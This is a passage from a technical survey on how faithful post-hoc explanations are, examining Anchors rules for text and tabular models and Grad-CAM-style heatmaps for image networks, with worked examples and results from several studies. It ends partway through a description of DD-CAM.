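This view considerably limits how explanations can be used. An explanation that reveals nothing suspicious is not evidence that the model is sound, because the method may have missed the real cause. Developers also have to choose their tests carefully. For example, the network may misclassify a wolf pasted onto grass simply because the image is unlike anything in its training data. Only people who can run the model can test an explanation. A refused loan applicant normally cannot, so the explanation in the refusal letter remains an untested hypothesis unless the lender or an outside examiner has checked it.

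## Whether an anchor names the features the model relied on

Unlike most post-hoc methods, Anchors tests an explanation before returning it. This can make it seem that anchors must be faithful. The developers of Alibi, the open-source implementation, write in their manual that a higher precision threshold "guarantees that the anchors are faithful to the model".

Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that an anchor rule is sufficient for the prediction with high probability, and that probability depends on the chosen perturbation distribution. A rule can meet this standard and still leave out a feature that the model used, because the prediction often stays the same when that feature changes. It can also include a feature that the model never used, because an unnecessary condition need not lower the rule's precision.

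### Words the model ignores

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, analysed when this happens for models that classify text. They studied an idealised version, exhaustive Anchors, because the real search takes shortcuts that are hard to reason about. Exhaustive Anchors considers every possible rule and works in three steps:

1. Keep every rule with a precision of at least 0.95.
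2. Of these, keep the shortest.
3. Of those, return the one with the highest precision, choosing at random if several tie.

Rule length replaces coverage here, as it does in the default text software. That software replaces each word outside the rule with probability 1/2. Each word added to a rule therefore halves its coverage, the share of altered texts to which the rule applies, so the shortest rule has the widest coverage.

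Lopardo and colleagues prove that exhaustive Anchors never includes a word that has no effect on the model's output, provided each rule's precision is computed exactly. Suppose a model's output depends only on whether "good" is present. The rules "good" and "good and service" both have a precision of 1, but the second is longer, so step 2 removes it. The proof relies on the procedure altering each word independently, so that keeping "service" doesn't make "good" more likely to remain.

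The proof no longer holds once the method has to estimate precision from samples. If a rule's true precision is 0.95, one batch of samples may give an estimate of 0.94, and another may give 0.96 for the same rule plus an irrelevant word. Only the longer rule would then meet the precision threshold.

Lopardo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a logistic model, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The word "indie" had a coefficient of zero, yet when they ran the default software 100 times on the same review, it appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors. Those anchors were uncommon, but they would have misled anyone who received one about the model. They blame the approximate search and note that similar examples are easy to construct.

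### Which words an anchor picks from a linear model

A linear model is a useful test because its coefficients show what it relies on. The models in this analysis represent a review by TF-IDF, which multiplies the number of times a word occurs by its inverse document frequency (IDF), a number that is larger for rarer words. The model's score is then:

score = constant + sum over words of (coefficient × count × IDF)

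For a classifier that calls a review positive when its score is above zero, Lopardo and colleagues prove that exhaustive Anchors picks words approximately in order of coefficient × IDF, highest first, until the rule is precise enough. It picks only words that count in favour of the prediction, which they find reassuring. The proof assumes that the rule covers no more than half of the text, and the approximation improves as the number of different words grows.

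This ranking ignores how many times each word occurs, so an anchor can begin with one word even when another contributed more to the prediction. Suppose coefficient × IDF is 3 for "great", which occurs once, and 1 for "fine", which occurs five times. "Fine" contributes 5 to the score and "great" contributes 3, but Anchors starts with "great" because fixing one occurrence of it raises the average score more. An occurrence outside the rule is kept half the time, so fixing it adds half of coefficient × IDF to the average score, which is 1.5 for "great" and 0.5 for "fine".

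To check the theory, Lopardo and colleagues trained logistic models on three sets of reviews and ran the default software ten times on each review that a model had classified as positive. They compared each anchor with an equally long list of the words ranked highest by coefficient × IDF. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either.

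| Reviews | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Model's probability below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Model's probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Two lists of equal length share about 90% of their words at a similarity of 0.82, and just under half at 0.32. The anchors therefore match the theory fairly well for low-confidence predictions, but poorly for the film reviews as a whole.

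Anchors do worse on confident predictions because many different anchors are valid for them. Suppose a model calls a review positive if it contains at least three words from a list of positive words, and one review contains ten of them. With no words fixed, at least three of the ten remain with probability 0.945, just under the threshold. Fixing any one of them raises this to 0.980, so there are ten equally good one-word anchors. If the review contained only three positive words, the anchor would have to include all three.

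Exhaustive Anchors would separate such candidates by their exact precision where possible, but the default software skips that step. Lopardo and colleagues explain in their shorter paper that the software picks one of several valid anchors at random. The rule it returns is true, but someone who sees a single word may think the prediction depended on it, even though the model would have given the same answer without it. The same problem arises for the loan applicant with both sufficient income and a guarantor, because the two one-condition rules tie on precision and coverage.

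For neural networks, Lopardo and colleagues replaced the coefficient with the gradient of the network's output with respect to each word. They tested networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers on the same three datasets. The similarity between the anchors and the gradient ranking ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 over all positive reviews, and from 0.68 to 0.83 for the least confident predictions. They suggest that anyone with access to a network could use its gradients directly, which would be faster and avoid the randomness of the search. They also conjecture that the pattern holds for any model with gradients. However, all of these networks used TF-IDF, which ignores word order, so the evidence doesn't extend to modern language models.

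The earlier paper *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) ranked words by their full contribution to a logistic model's score, including how often each word appeared. Measured against this ranking, Anchors had similarities of 0.67, 0.29 and 0.22 on the same datasets. LIME did better, partly because it is designed to rank words by importance, while Anchors is designed to find the shortest list of words that is enough to secure the prediction. LIME also took less time.

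The difference also shows in a model that classifies a review as positive if it contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "good". For a review with all three words, LIME gives weight to all of them, while Anchors returns only "good". That word is sufficient for the prediction, but the anchor omits "not" and "bad", which together are also sufficient.

### How repetition removes a word

Anchors can also omit a word that the model requires. Lopardo and colleagues consider a model that classifies a review as positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly consists of those two words.

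Now suppose "good" occurs once and "very" occurs m times, as in "very very very good". If the rule contains only "good", the software keeps that word and replaces each "very" with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The prediction changes only if every "very" disappears:

precision of the rule "good" = 1 − (1/2)^m

| Occurrences of "very" | Precision of the rule "good" | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
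| 1 | 0.5 | "very" and "good" |
| 2 | 0.75 | "very" and "good" |
| 3 | 0.875 | "very" and "good" |
| 4 | 0.9375 | "very" and "good" |
| 5 | 0.969 | "good" |

When "very" occurs a fifth time, the shorter rule passes the 0.95 threshold and "very" drops out of the explanation, even though the model still rejects every review without it. Lopardo and colleagues confirmed the effect with the default software, although the sampling and the approximate search made the results vary somewhat. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would only postpone the problem until "very" occurred seven times.

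The rule "good" has a precision of 0.969 among altered copies of this review, nearly all of which still contain a "very". The model gives a negative answer to every review that contains "good" but not "very", so the rule, which predicts a positive answer, could be far less precise on new reviews.

This happens because the Anchors software treats each occurrence of a word separately. LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, and Lopardo and Garreau confirm that LIME gives "very" and "good" equal weight however often each appears. If Anchors did the same, the precision of "good" alone would be 0.5 for any number of occurrences, and "very" would stay in the rule.

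### What replaces a missing word

The 2018 Anchors paper describes replacing words with similar ones, but the software released with it by default replaces them with "UNK", a marker for an unknown word. Lopardo and colleagues found that, as of February 2023, this software did not offer the paper's method at all. Alibi does offer it, but also defaults to "UNK", with a probability of 0.5, according to *anchor text*, a reference page from Seldon, the company that develops Alibi.

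Replacing a word with "UNK" has the same effect on a TF-IDF model as deleting it, because "UNK" is not in the model's vocabulary. Other models receive a sentence full of "UNK" tokens, unlike anything people write, so their predictions may reveal little about how they handle ordinary text.

How the software perturbs the text can change the anchor, even for a simple model. Suppose a model calls a review positive if it contains "good", "great" or "nice". If the software perturbs "The food is good" by deleting words, the anchor is "good", because the prediction changes half the time when that word isn't held fixed. If the software instead replaces "good" only with "great" or "nice", the prediction never changes, so even the empty rule, which fixes no words, has a precision of 1. Both results are correct, but the first shows the effect of removing praise and the second shows the effect of rephrasing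 it.

A third option is to let a language model such as BERT fill the gaps. Lopardo and colleagues tried this on 50 restaurant reviews with the 3-layer network. The anchors still matched the gradient ranking well, with a similarity of 0.83, but they were longer than with "UNK", and the software took ten times as long to run.

### Real rows and overwritten rows

There are two obvious ways to test a rule on tabular data, and the choice between them matters when features are correlated. One is to draw real rows that satisfy the rule. The other is to draw random rows and overwrite the features in the rule with values that satisfy it.

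Suppose a lender's model approves everyone with sufficient income and ignores postcode. Of 100 past applicants, 52 live in the north of the city, and 50 of those have sufficient income. None of the other 48 does. The two procedures then give these results for an approved applicant from the north:

| Rule | Precision, real rows | Precision, overwritten rows | Share of applicants covered |
|---|---|---|---|
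| Sufficient income | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Northern postcode | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

With real rows, the postcode rule passes the threshold and covers more applicants, so Anchors would return it. The rule predicts the model's decisions well but names a feature the model never uses, which is the error in Rudin's race example. Overwriting avoids this error because writing a northern postcode into a random row doesn't change the income, which is too low for half of the altered applicants.

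The comments in Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*, the part of Alibi that handles tables, describe drawing training rows that satisfy the rule and replacing the rest of each row with arbitrary values. The code instead starts with random training rows, whether or not they satisfy the rule, and overwrites the features in the rule with values from other rows that do satisfy it. If the data contain too few such rows, it combines values from rows that satisfy only part of the rule. Because Alibi overwrites these features, it would correctly reject the postcode rule in this example.

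However, overwriting creates applicants who could not exist, such as a husband who has never married, and the search may have to add conditions to the rule just to exclude them.

### Dividing numbers into bins

Overwriting doesn't fully protect against irrelevant features, because Anchors divides numerical features into ranges, or bins. Seldon's *anchor tabular* gives the quartiles as Alibi's default boundaries, so each of the four bins holds about a quarter of the training data. A rule can only use those boundaries, even if the model's cut-off lies elsewhere.

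Suppose the quartiles of income are $30,000, $40,000 and $60,000, and the model approves anyone who earns at least $50,000. An applicant who earns $55,000 satisfies the condition "income above $40,000". If half of the people between $40,000 and $60,000 earn at least $50,000, this condition has a precision of only 0.75. No combination of the available income conditions that the applicant satisfies does better.

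Adding the irrelevant postcode can now raise the rule's precision. Alibi copies the income and the postcode together from a row that satisfies the whole rule, so once the rule includes a northern postcode, the incomes come from northern applicants. If 97% of northern applicants who earn more than $40,000 also earn at least $50,000, the precision rises to 0.97 and the rule with the postcode passes. Although the model never uses postcode, adding it to the rule compensates for the badly placed income boundary.

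Keeping the applicant's exact income of $55,000 in every altered row would avoid this, but the test would then not cover someone earning $45,000, to whom the rule also applies. Finer bins would help more, but would also make rules narrower.

Another solution is to use the model's own cut-offs. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, do this for models made of many decision trees. They turn every path through every tree into a candidate rule, then select the rules that are relevant to the prediction. Every set of conditions therefore comes from an actual tree in the model. The method needs access to the trees, and 100 trees, each six questions deep, can produce up to 6,400 candidates. A path through one tree also doesn't determine the whole ensemble's prediction, and Takemura and Inoue do not claim that their explanations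 are formally correct.

### Repeated runs

Anchors relies on random samples, so it can return different rules for the same model and input. Lopardo and colleagues ran it ten times on each of a set of restaurant reviews, using the ten-layer network. For half of the reviews, the similarity to the gradient ranking was the same in every run, but for others it varied considerably.

Longer texts make this worse. Lopardo and colleagues compared the default software with a search through all possible rules, which still estimated precision from samples, on restaurant reviews averaging 11 words and Yelp reviews averaging 133. For two simple rule-based models, the two searches returned the same anchors on both datasets. For the other three models, the similarity between their anchors was 0.87 to 0.93 on the restaurant reviews but 0.68 to 0.75 on Yelp. The full search is too slow to be a practical replacement.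 The experiment took about half an hour on the restaurant reviews and more than 24 hours on Yelp.

Default settings can add to the instability. Seldon's *anchor tabular distributed*, which documents a parallel version of the table software, lists defaults of one candidate rule per round, a tolerance of 0.15 and a δ of 0.1, all looser than in the 2018 paper. With only one candidate per round, the search can't recover from a bad early choice, and the wider tolerance makes such a choice more likely.

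Users can fix the random seed so that the software returns the same rule every time, but the result is still arbitrary, since another seed might have produced a different one. Running the method several times and reporting how often each feature appears would be more informative, although each run requires more computation.

### Searching for exceptions

Sampling can't show that a rule has no exceptions. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, looked for exceptions with a solver, a program that either finds an input meeting a set of logical constraints or proves that there is none. They translated boosted trees into such constraints and, for each anchor, checked whether any possible input satisfied the rule but received a different prediction.

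Such an exception existed for more than 99% of the anchors on two of the five datasets, and for more than 80% on two others.

One example is a model that sorts animals into seven classes. For a pit viper, which the model classifies as a reptile, Anchors returned this rule: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset also satisfies the rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The solver's explanation had six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The model classifies every possible animal that meets all six as a reptile.

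This example also shows that an anchor can name a feature the model never used. The model consists of seven trees that each test a single feature, so it uses at most seven features. These must include all six features in the solver's explanation, because the solver could have dropped any feature the model ignores. The model therefore uses at most one other feature. But the anchor includes both hair and teeth, neither of which is in the solver's explanation, so at least one of its four conditions concerns a feature the model doesn't use.

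The high failure rates are less damaging than they look, because Ribeiro and colleagues promised only that exceptions would be rare. Suppose inputs have 12 yes-or-no features and a rule fixes three of them, so that 512 inputs satisfy the rule. If those inputs are all equally likely, up to 25 can receive a different prediction while the precision stays at 0.95 or above. A single exception is enough to fail the solver's test, so an anchor can meet the original guarantee and still count as a failure here.

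The results show that changing the other features can change the prediction even when the anchor still holds, although a refused applicant might well read the rule as a guarantee. But the percentages measure how many anchors have at least one exception, not how many exceptions each anchor has, so they can't show whether the precision estimates were wrong.

Some exceptions may also be impossible in practice. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, acknowledge that formal checks consider even combinations of values that never occur. They find that the estimated correctness of LIME, SHAP and Anchors can improve significantly when the solver excludes these. However, the toad is a real animal from the dataset, so this defence does not apply to it.

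### Explanations with a proof

The obvious fix is to replace the 95% guarantee with a proof. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with every feature of the input and considers them one at a time. It drops a feature if a solver proves that the remaining features still guarantee the prediction, and keeps the feature otherwise. The result is a list of features that guarantees the prediction, and no feature can be removed from it without losing that guarantee. Their tool can also check an existing anchor, repair it if it has exceptions, and remove conditions that it can prove unnecessary.

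For the refused loan applicant, the procedure keeps both insufficient income and the missing guarantor. Unlike Anchors, it keeps both even if guarantors are rare, because a proof must hold in every case.

This strict version never includes a feature the model ignores, because dropping such a feature cannot affect the guarantee. It still doesn't produce a unique answer. For the applicant with both sufficient income and a guarantor, it returns whichever of the two it checks last.

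Proofs also have costs:

- **Access.** The solver needs a complete logical description of the model, whereas Anchors needs only its outputs. An outsider who can only submit applications to a lender cannot use it.
- **Computation.** The procedure asks the solver one question per feature, but each question can be very hard. For boosted trees, Ignatiev and colleagues report running times generally comparable to those of LIME and Anchors. Their method was far less efficient on neural networks. Finding the shortest possible explanation is harder again.
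- **Length.** A rule with no exceptions often needs more conditions, as the pit viper shows.

Yu and colleagues try to shorten these explanations by giving the solver background knowledge. They search the training data for rules that hold without exception, such as "every husband is married", and have the solver ignore inputs that break them. In their example, a model predicts that a married man with a sales job and a high-school education earns at least $50,000. The strict explanation contains his education, marital status, occupation and relationship ("husband"). The background rule makes marital status unnecessary, so the other three conditions are enough.

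The quality of these explanations depends on the data, since a rule that holds for every past applicant may fail for the next one. Yu and colleagues therefore report which background rules each explanation used, so that a person can reject any that look accidental. They also limit the search for rules, because a dataset can contain a great many rules, most of which never shorten an explanation.

Background knowledge also brings back the postcode problem. Suppose a model uses marital status and ignores the relationship feature. Once the solver is given the rule that every husband is married, "husband" alone guarantees the prediction. If the procedure tests marital status first, it drops that feature and then has to keep "husband", which the model never used. The shorter explanation is correct for all realistic applicants, but it names the wrong feature. Someone checking whether a lender's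 model uses marital status would need the strict version, even though it also covers applicants who could never exist.

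## Whether a Grad-CAM heatmap marks the regions the network used

Grad-CAM can give its highest value to a location that had no effect on the score. For example, suppose a network has one feature map with two locations, A and B. The map has the value 2 at A and 3 at B, and the class score is four times the value at A.

| | Location A | Location B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient of the score | 4 | 0 |
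| Grad-CAM (average gradient × map) | 4 | 6 |
| HiResCAM (gradient × map at each location) | 8 | 0 |

The average gradient is 2, and Grad-CAM applies it to both locations. B gets the higher value only because the filter responded more strongly there, even though the score does not depend on B. HiResCAM instead multiplies the map by the gradient at each location, which assigns the full score of 8 to A and 0 to B.

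Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single number, so it can strengthen, weaken or reverse a whole map but can't change one part of it relative to another.

### The proof and its condition

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, introduced HiResCAM and proved that it is exact for one kind of network. In that kind, the last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer, which has a separate learned weight for every value in every map:

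class score = constant + sum over maps and locations of (weight × value)

The gradient for each value is then its weight. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its gradient and adds up the results at each location, so its heatmap contains exactly the terms that make up the score, apart from the constant. Grad-CAM first averages the weights for each map, which the network never does.

The proof does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, and Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for either method on such networks.

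Many other networks, including ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, average each feature map before the final layer, as CAM requires. The gradients within each map are then identical, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap at the last convolutional layer. The averaging flaw therefore does not affect the usual Grad-CAM map of an unmodified ResNet, but it can affect VGG-16, which most of the original Grad-CAM experiments used.

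Draelos and Carin removed the averaging step from a ResNet and a DenseNet and trained both on photographs of 20 kinds of object. They then measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations the network had used. For Grad-CAM, the average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the network and the object. For HiResCAM it was always zero, as the proof guarantees. The Grad-CAM distances show that Grad-CAM's averaging alters the heatmaps of networks that nobody had deliberately obstructed. It is hard to tell from these distances how misleading a map would look.

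Draelos and Carin also showed 42 crowdworkers pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps for 250 combinations of image and class. For most classes, the workers more often described the Grad-CAM map as bigger, smoother and more focused on the named object. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM map bigger and 14% called the HiResCAM map bigger. Grad-CAM also matched the true outlines of objects slightly better, with an average overlap on the ResNet of 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM spreads colour beyond the regions the network used, and so often covers more of the object. Grad-CAM, the less faithful method, therefore did better on location and appearance, which much of the original evidence for it measured.

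The error can also make a sound network seem to rely on the wrong regions. On CT scans with two lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for the same network and scans.

### A network that cannot use part of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested Grad-CAM on networks they had prevented from using the lower part of the picture. They began with a theorem about a small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. Its weights are random, as they would be before training, except that those for the lower half of the grid are zero, so the lower half of the picture can't affect the score, apart from a narrow strip near the boundary.

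By the theorem, if the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the picture is not completely black, even in the half the network does not use. The guaranteed minimum is higher for brighter patches and for networks with more filters.

"Expected" means averaged over all random networks of this kind. In any one network, the weighted sum at a given location is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. The theorem therefore implies that Grad-CAM's formula doesn't prevent the heatmap from highlighting the unused half, but not that every unused patch lights up in every network.

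To check whether training removes the problem, Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet. Its final grid has 14 rows, and they fixed at zero the weights that connect the bottom nine to the next layer, so the bottom 24% of the picture, which they call the dead zone, can't influence the output. The network's top five guesses still included the right label for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

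They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each showing one animal in the usable area and another of the same class mostly in the dead zone. For the first set, they joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another. For the second, they used an image generator to draw one animal above the other, which avoids a visible seam. To measure how much of the heatmap fell in the dead zone, they divided the square root of the sum of the squared heatmap values there by the same quantity for the whole heatmap.

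| Method | How it weights the feature maps | Dead zone, joined photographs | Dead zone, generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at each location | 0% | 0% |
| Score-CAM | Effect of using the map as a mask on the picture | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the score when the map is set to zero | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted average of positive gradients | 28.8% | 28.5% |
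| Opti-CAM | Search for the weights that give the highest score | 32.7% | 32.0% |

The measure uses squares, so a score of 22.7% means that the dead zone held about 5% of the sum of squares, not nearly a quarter of the colour. Grad-CAM put much less colour there than an evenly coloured heatmap, which would score 49%, but it should have put none there. Every method that uses one weight per map made the same mistake.

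HiResCAM avoided it because the gradient is zero wherever the mask cuts the connection. However, its heatmaps were blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, far more than the dead zone. The fifth grid row is the lowest the network still uses. In the enlarged heatmap, that row covers roughly pixel rows 65 to 80, but the filters that compute it use pixels as far down as row 170. A paw at row 150 could change the label, yet HiResCAM would leave it uncoloured. The heatmap correctly marks which cells of the final grid the network used, but not which parts of the photograph.

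### How far the masked network speaks for ordinary ones

The mask is an extreme version of something that can happen in any VGG-type network. The first fully connected layer has separate weights for each location, so some locations can affect the output more than others. ImageNet photographs usually have the object in the middle, so training could plausibly leave the weights near the edges small, though not zero. Nobody knows in advance which regions an ordinary network doesn't use. The experiment proves that Grad-CAM can colour unused regions in a network that works reasonably well, but it doesn't measure how often this happens without a mask.

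This result is even weaker evidence about networks that average their feature maps. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify the single linear layer in their theorem by noting that this design has been dominant since ResNet. But a ResNet averages each map before that layer, so it has no separate weights for the lower half that could be set to zero. They leave an extension to ResNet-like networks for future work, and Draelos and Carin's result already implies that averaging the gradients does no harm at the last layer of a standard ResNet.

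Grad-CAM may colour a region the network never used if the network flattens its feature maps and passes them through fully connected layers, as VGG-16 does. If the network instead averages each map and then applies one linear layer, Grad-CAM's values before the ReLU are exact for the final grid. A developer can therefore check whether this flaw is possible by looking at the network's final layers.

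### What else the heatmap leaves out

Even an exact map of the final grid shows only roughly which parts of the photograph the network used. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the last grid of a standard ResNet has only 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the grid smooths the outlines but adds no information about what the network used. As the masked network showed, each cell also depends on an area much larger than the one it covers. A red patch over the edge of a lung could therefore be partly due to something beside the lung.

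Grad-CAM's ReLU removes evidence against the class, so a hospital's tag that lowers the score for "pneumonia" looks the same on the heatmap as a tag the network ignored. Someone who thinks to make a map with reversed gradients could find the tag.

A network can also use the absence of something. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe a dataset in which one class has a watermark along the top edge and the other has one along the bottom. A network could recognise the second class by the lack of a watermark along the top edge. A faithful heatmap might then highlight that edge, and most readers would probably mistake this for a fault in the method.

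Because scaling discards magnitude, comparisons between heatmaps of different images are also unreliable. Suppose a tag adds 1 to the score in each of two X-rays. In the first, the diseased area adds 10, so the tag appears at 0.1 and is barely visible. In the second, the diseased area adds only 0.5, so the tag appears at 1 and is bright red.

An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but its gradients usually vary across locations, even in a ResNet, so Grad-CAM's averaging would distort the map again. HiResCAM's guarantee would also no longer hold, because more non-linear layers lie between the map and the score.

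### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspected

People often use heatmaps in the hope of exposing a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal shortcuts because the test data often contain the same shortcuts as the training data, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains.

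Heatmaps have sometimes helped. For a network that confused doctors with nurses, they drew attention to faces and hairstyles. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) describes two skin-lesion models that separated the classes equally well. Grad-CAM and SHAP maps suggested that one was using the dark corners of the images. Covering the corners and running the model again would test this directly. The paper also warns that checking heatmaps by eye will probably become impractical for large test sets.

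Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and name dog breeds. They trained other networks on altered copies of the data, in which one class always had a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

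To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag, stripes or blur to images that it had not assigned to the altered class, and measured how often it switched to that class. A network counted as a shortcut network if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

The heatmaps came from four methods that score individual pixels, and Grad-CAM was not among them. The researchers compared heatmaps with a standard measure of visual similarity, on which they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays with the hospital tag:

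| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map of a tagged image, and a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, and a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

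When the tag was in the picture, the shortcut network's heatmaps marked it, but the normal network's heatmaps marked it almost as much, even though that network did not use the tag. For plain gradients on dog breeds, the normal network's maps resembled the tag-only map more closely than the shortcut network's did (0.76 against 0.71). A developer who saw a highlighted tag could easily conclude that the network had used it when it had not.

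The comparison on untagged images represents the situation of a developer who has no tagged image. With guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps looked very similar. With the other methods they differed more, so the shortcut may have left some trace. But two separately trained networks could produce different maps for many reasons, and a developer normally has only one network. The maps also couldn't mark the tag, because it wasn't in the image, and the same limit applies to Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested do not reliably reveal an unknown shortcut.

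The blurred background was harder still. All four methods struggled to indicate it, even when the researchers knew it was there.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group, but not the other, that the network might rely on irrelevant signals. Some participants saw only predictions, and others also saw one kind of explanation, such as TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images.

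For shortcut networks, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions, whether or not they had received the warning. Among people without the warning, it was 3 for every kind of explanation, including SmoothGrad heatmaps. The explanations may have made people somewhat more doubtful, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so they did not clearly reject the networks. The median fell below 3 only among people who had received the warning and saw TCAV, which works only if someone already suspects the right concept.

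*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposed a way to compare all kinds of explanation method on this task. Even a method that scores well still depends on a person recognising the shortcut in its output.

### Planted shortcuts and Grad-CAM

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested Grad-CAM in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained a ResNet to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays after adding an artefact (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction) to between 0% and 100% of the positive cases. They looked only at images where adding the artefact reversed the prediction, so the network was relying on it. For each heatmap, they measured how many of the artefact's pixels were among the 10% with the highest values.

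SHAP performed best of the five post-hoc methods, and the gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, performed poorly. SHAP was excellent at finding the tag but struggled with the bright lines. Sun and colleagues attribute its success with the tag to the tag's small size, which makes it likely that one of SHAP's patches covers it completely. Attri-Net, a network designed to be interpretable, makes a map for each disease and bases its prediction on those maps. In the examples with bright lines, only Attri-Net marked them in a form people could read.

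The coarse grid is a more likely cause of Grad-CAM's poor result here than averaging, which probably had little effect because the network was a standard ResNet. A thin line crosses grid cells that also contain a wide strip of ordinary tissue, so the heatmap shows a broad patch of colour, and many of the top 10% of pixels fall beside the artefact. If the grid is the cause, switching to HiResCAM would not have helped.

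Planted shortcuts create a difficulty because a network may learn the task without them. Zhou, Booth and colleagues found this in an earlier test that put dogs and birds on different backgrounds. A network could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so a correct heatmap need not mark only the background.

To avoid the problem, they gave photographs of two similar bird species random labels, then added an artefact, such as a watermark or a change of brightness, to every photograph with one of the two labels. The species was then unrelated to the label, so a network could be accurate only by using the artefact. They trained 100 networks, and 70% of them reached an accuracy above 95%. In a correct heatmap, nearly all of the values should fall in the area that the artefact affects.

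None of the five methods, which included Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, consistently identified the artefact. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its values in the affected area when the artefact covered 40% of the image. A random heatmap would place 40% there. This test is stricter than most because it rules out the possibility that the network used something else.

Some evidence also favours Grad-CAM. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) compared several methods and found that Grad-CAM and plain gradients were the least likely to highlight features that didn't matter. Zhou, Booth and colleagues criticise this benchmark's assumptions too, but its result is compatible with theirs, because a method that rarely highlights irrelevant features can still miss much of what the network used.

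Developers can also look for shortcuts by changing the images instead of reading heatmaps. In *Mask of truth* (2024), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues covered the medically relevant parts of chest X-rays and eye photographs and checked whether networks could still classify them. A network that still does well must be using something else. This test revealed a possible shortcut in one of the eye datasets without anyone having to guess beforehand what it was. The method requires knowing which parts of the image are relevant, and it can miss a shortcut inside them. Another way is to generate edited images in which a particular feature appears or disappears, as *RoentMod* (2025) does for chest X-rays. These edits look more natural than a blank mask, but the generator may introduce other, unintended changes.

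### Repairs and what they give up

Draelos and Carin recommend that, for sensitive uses, developers either choose a network that averages its feature maps and explain it with CAM, or choose one that ends in a single fully connected layer and explain it with HiResCAM. Both options guarantee a correct account of the final grid. But they restrict the choice of network, and neither makes the grid finer or narrows the area each cell depends on. HiResCAM maps are also somewhat less smooth and cover less than Grad-CAM maps, which makes them less useful for outlining objects.

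Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM replace gradients with experiments on the network. Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and records how far the class score falls. This measures each map's effect directly, but the network has to run again for every map. Ablation-CAM still applies a single weight to each whole map, which is why it coloured the dead zone about as much as Grad-CAM did.

Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, changed the question. Grad-CAM adds up all the feature maps, often hundreds of them, and Khadka and colleagues argue that this clutters the heatmap. DD-CAM looks for a small set of maps that is enough to preserve the network's decision. It adapts delta debugging, a technique that programmers use to find which parts of an input make a program crash:

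1. Split the feature maps into two groups.
2. Set one group to zero and run the last layers of the network. If the top label stays the same, discard that group and start again with the rest.
3. If neither group can go, split the maps into smaller groups and repeat.
4. Stop when removing any single remaining map would change the label.

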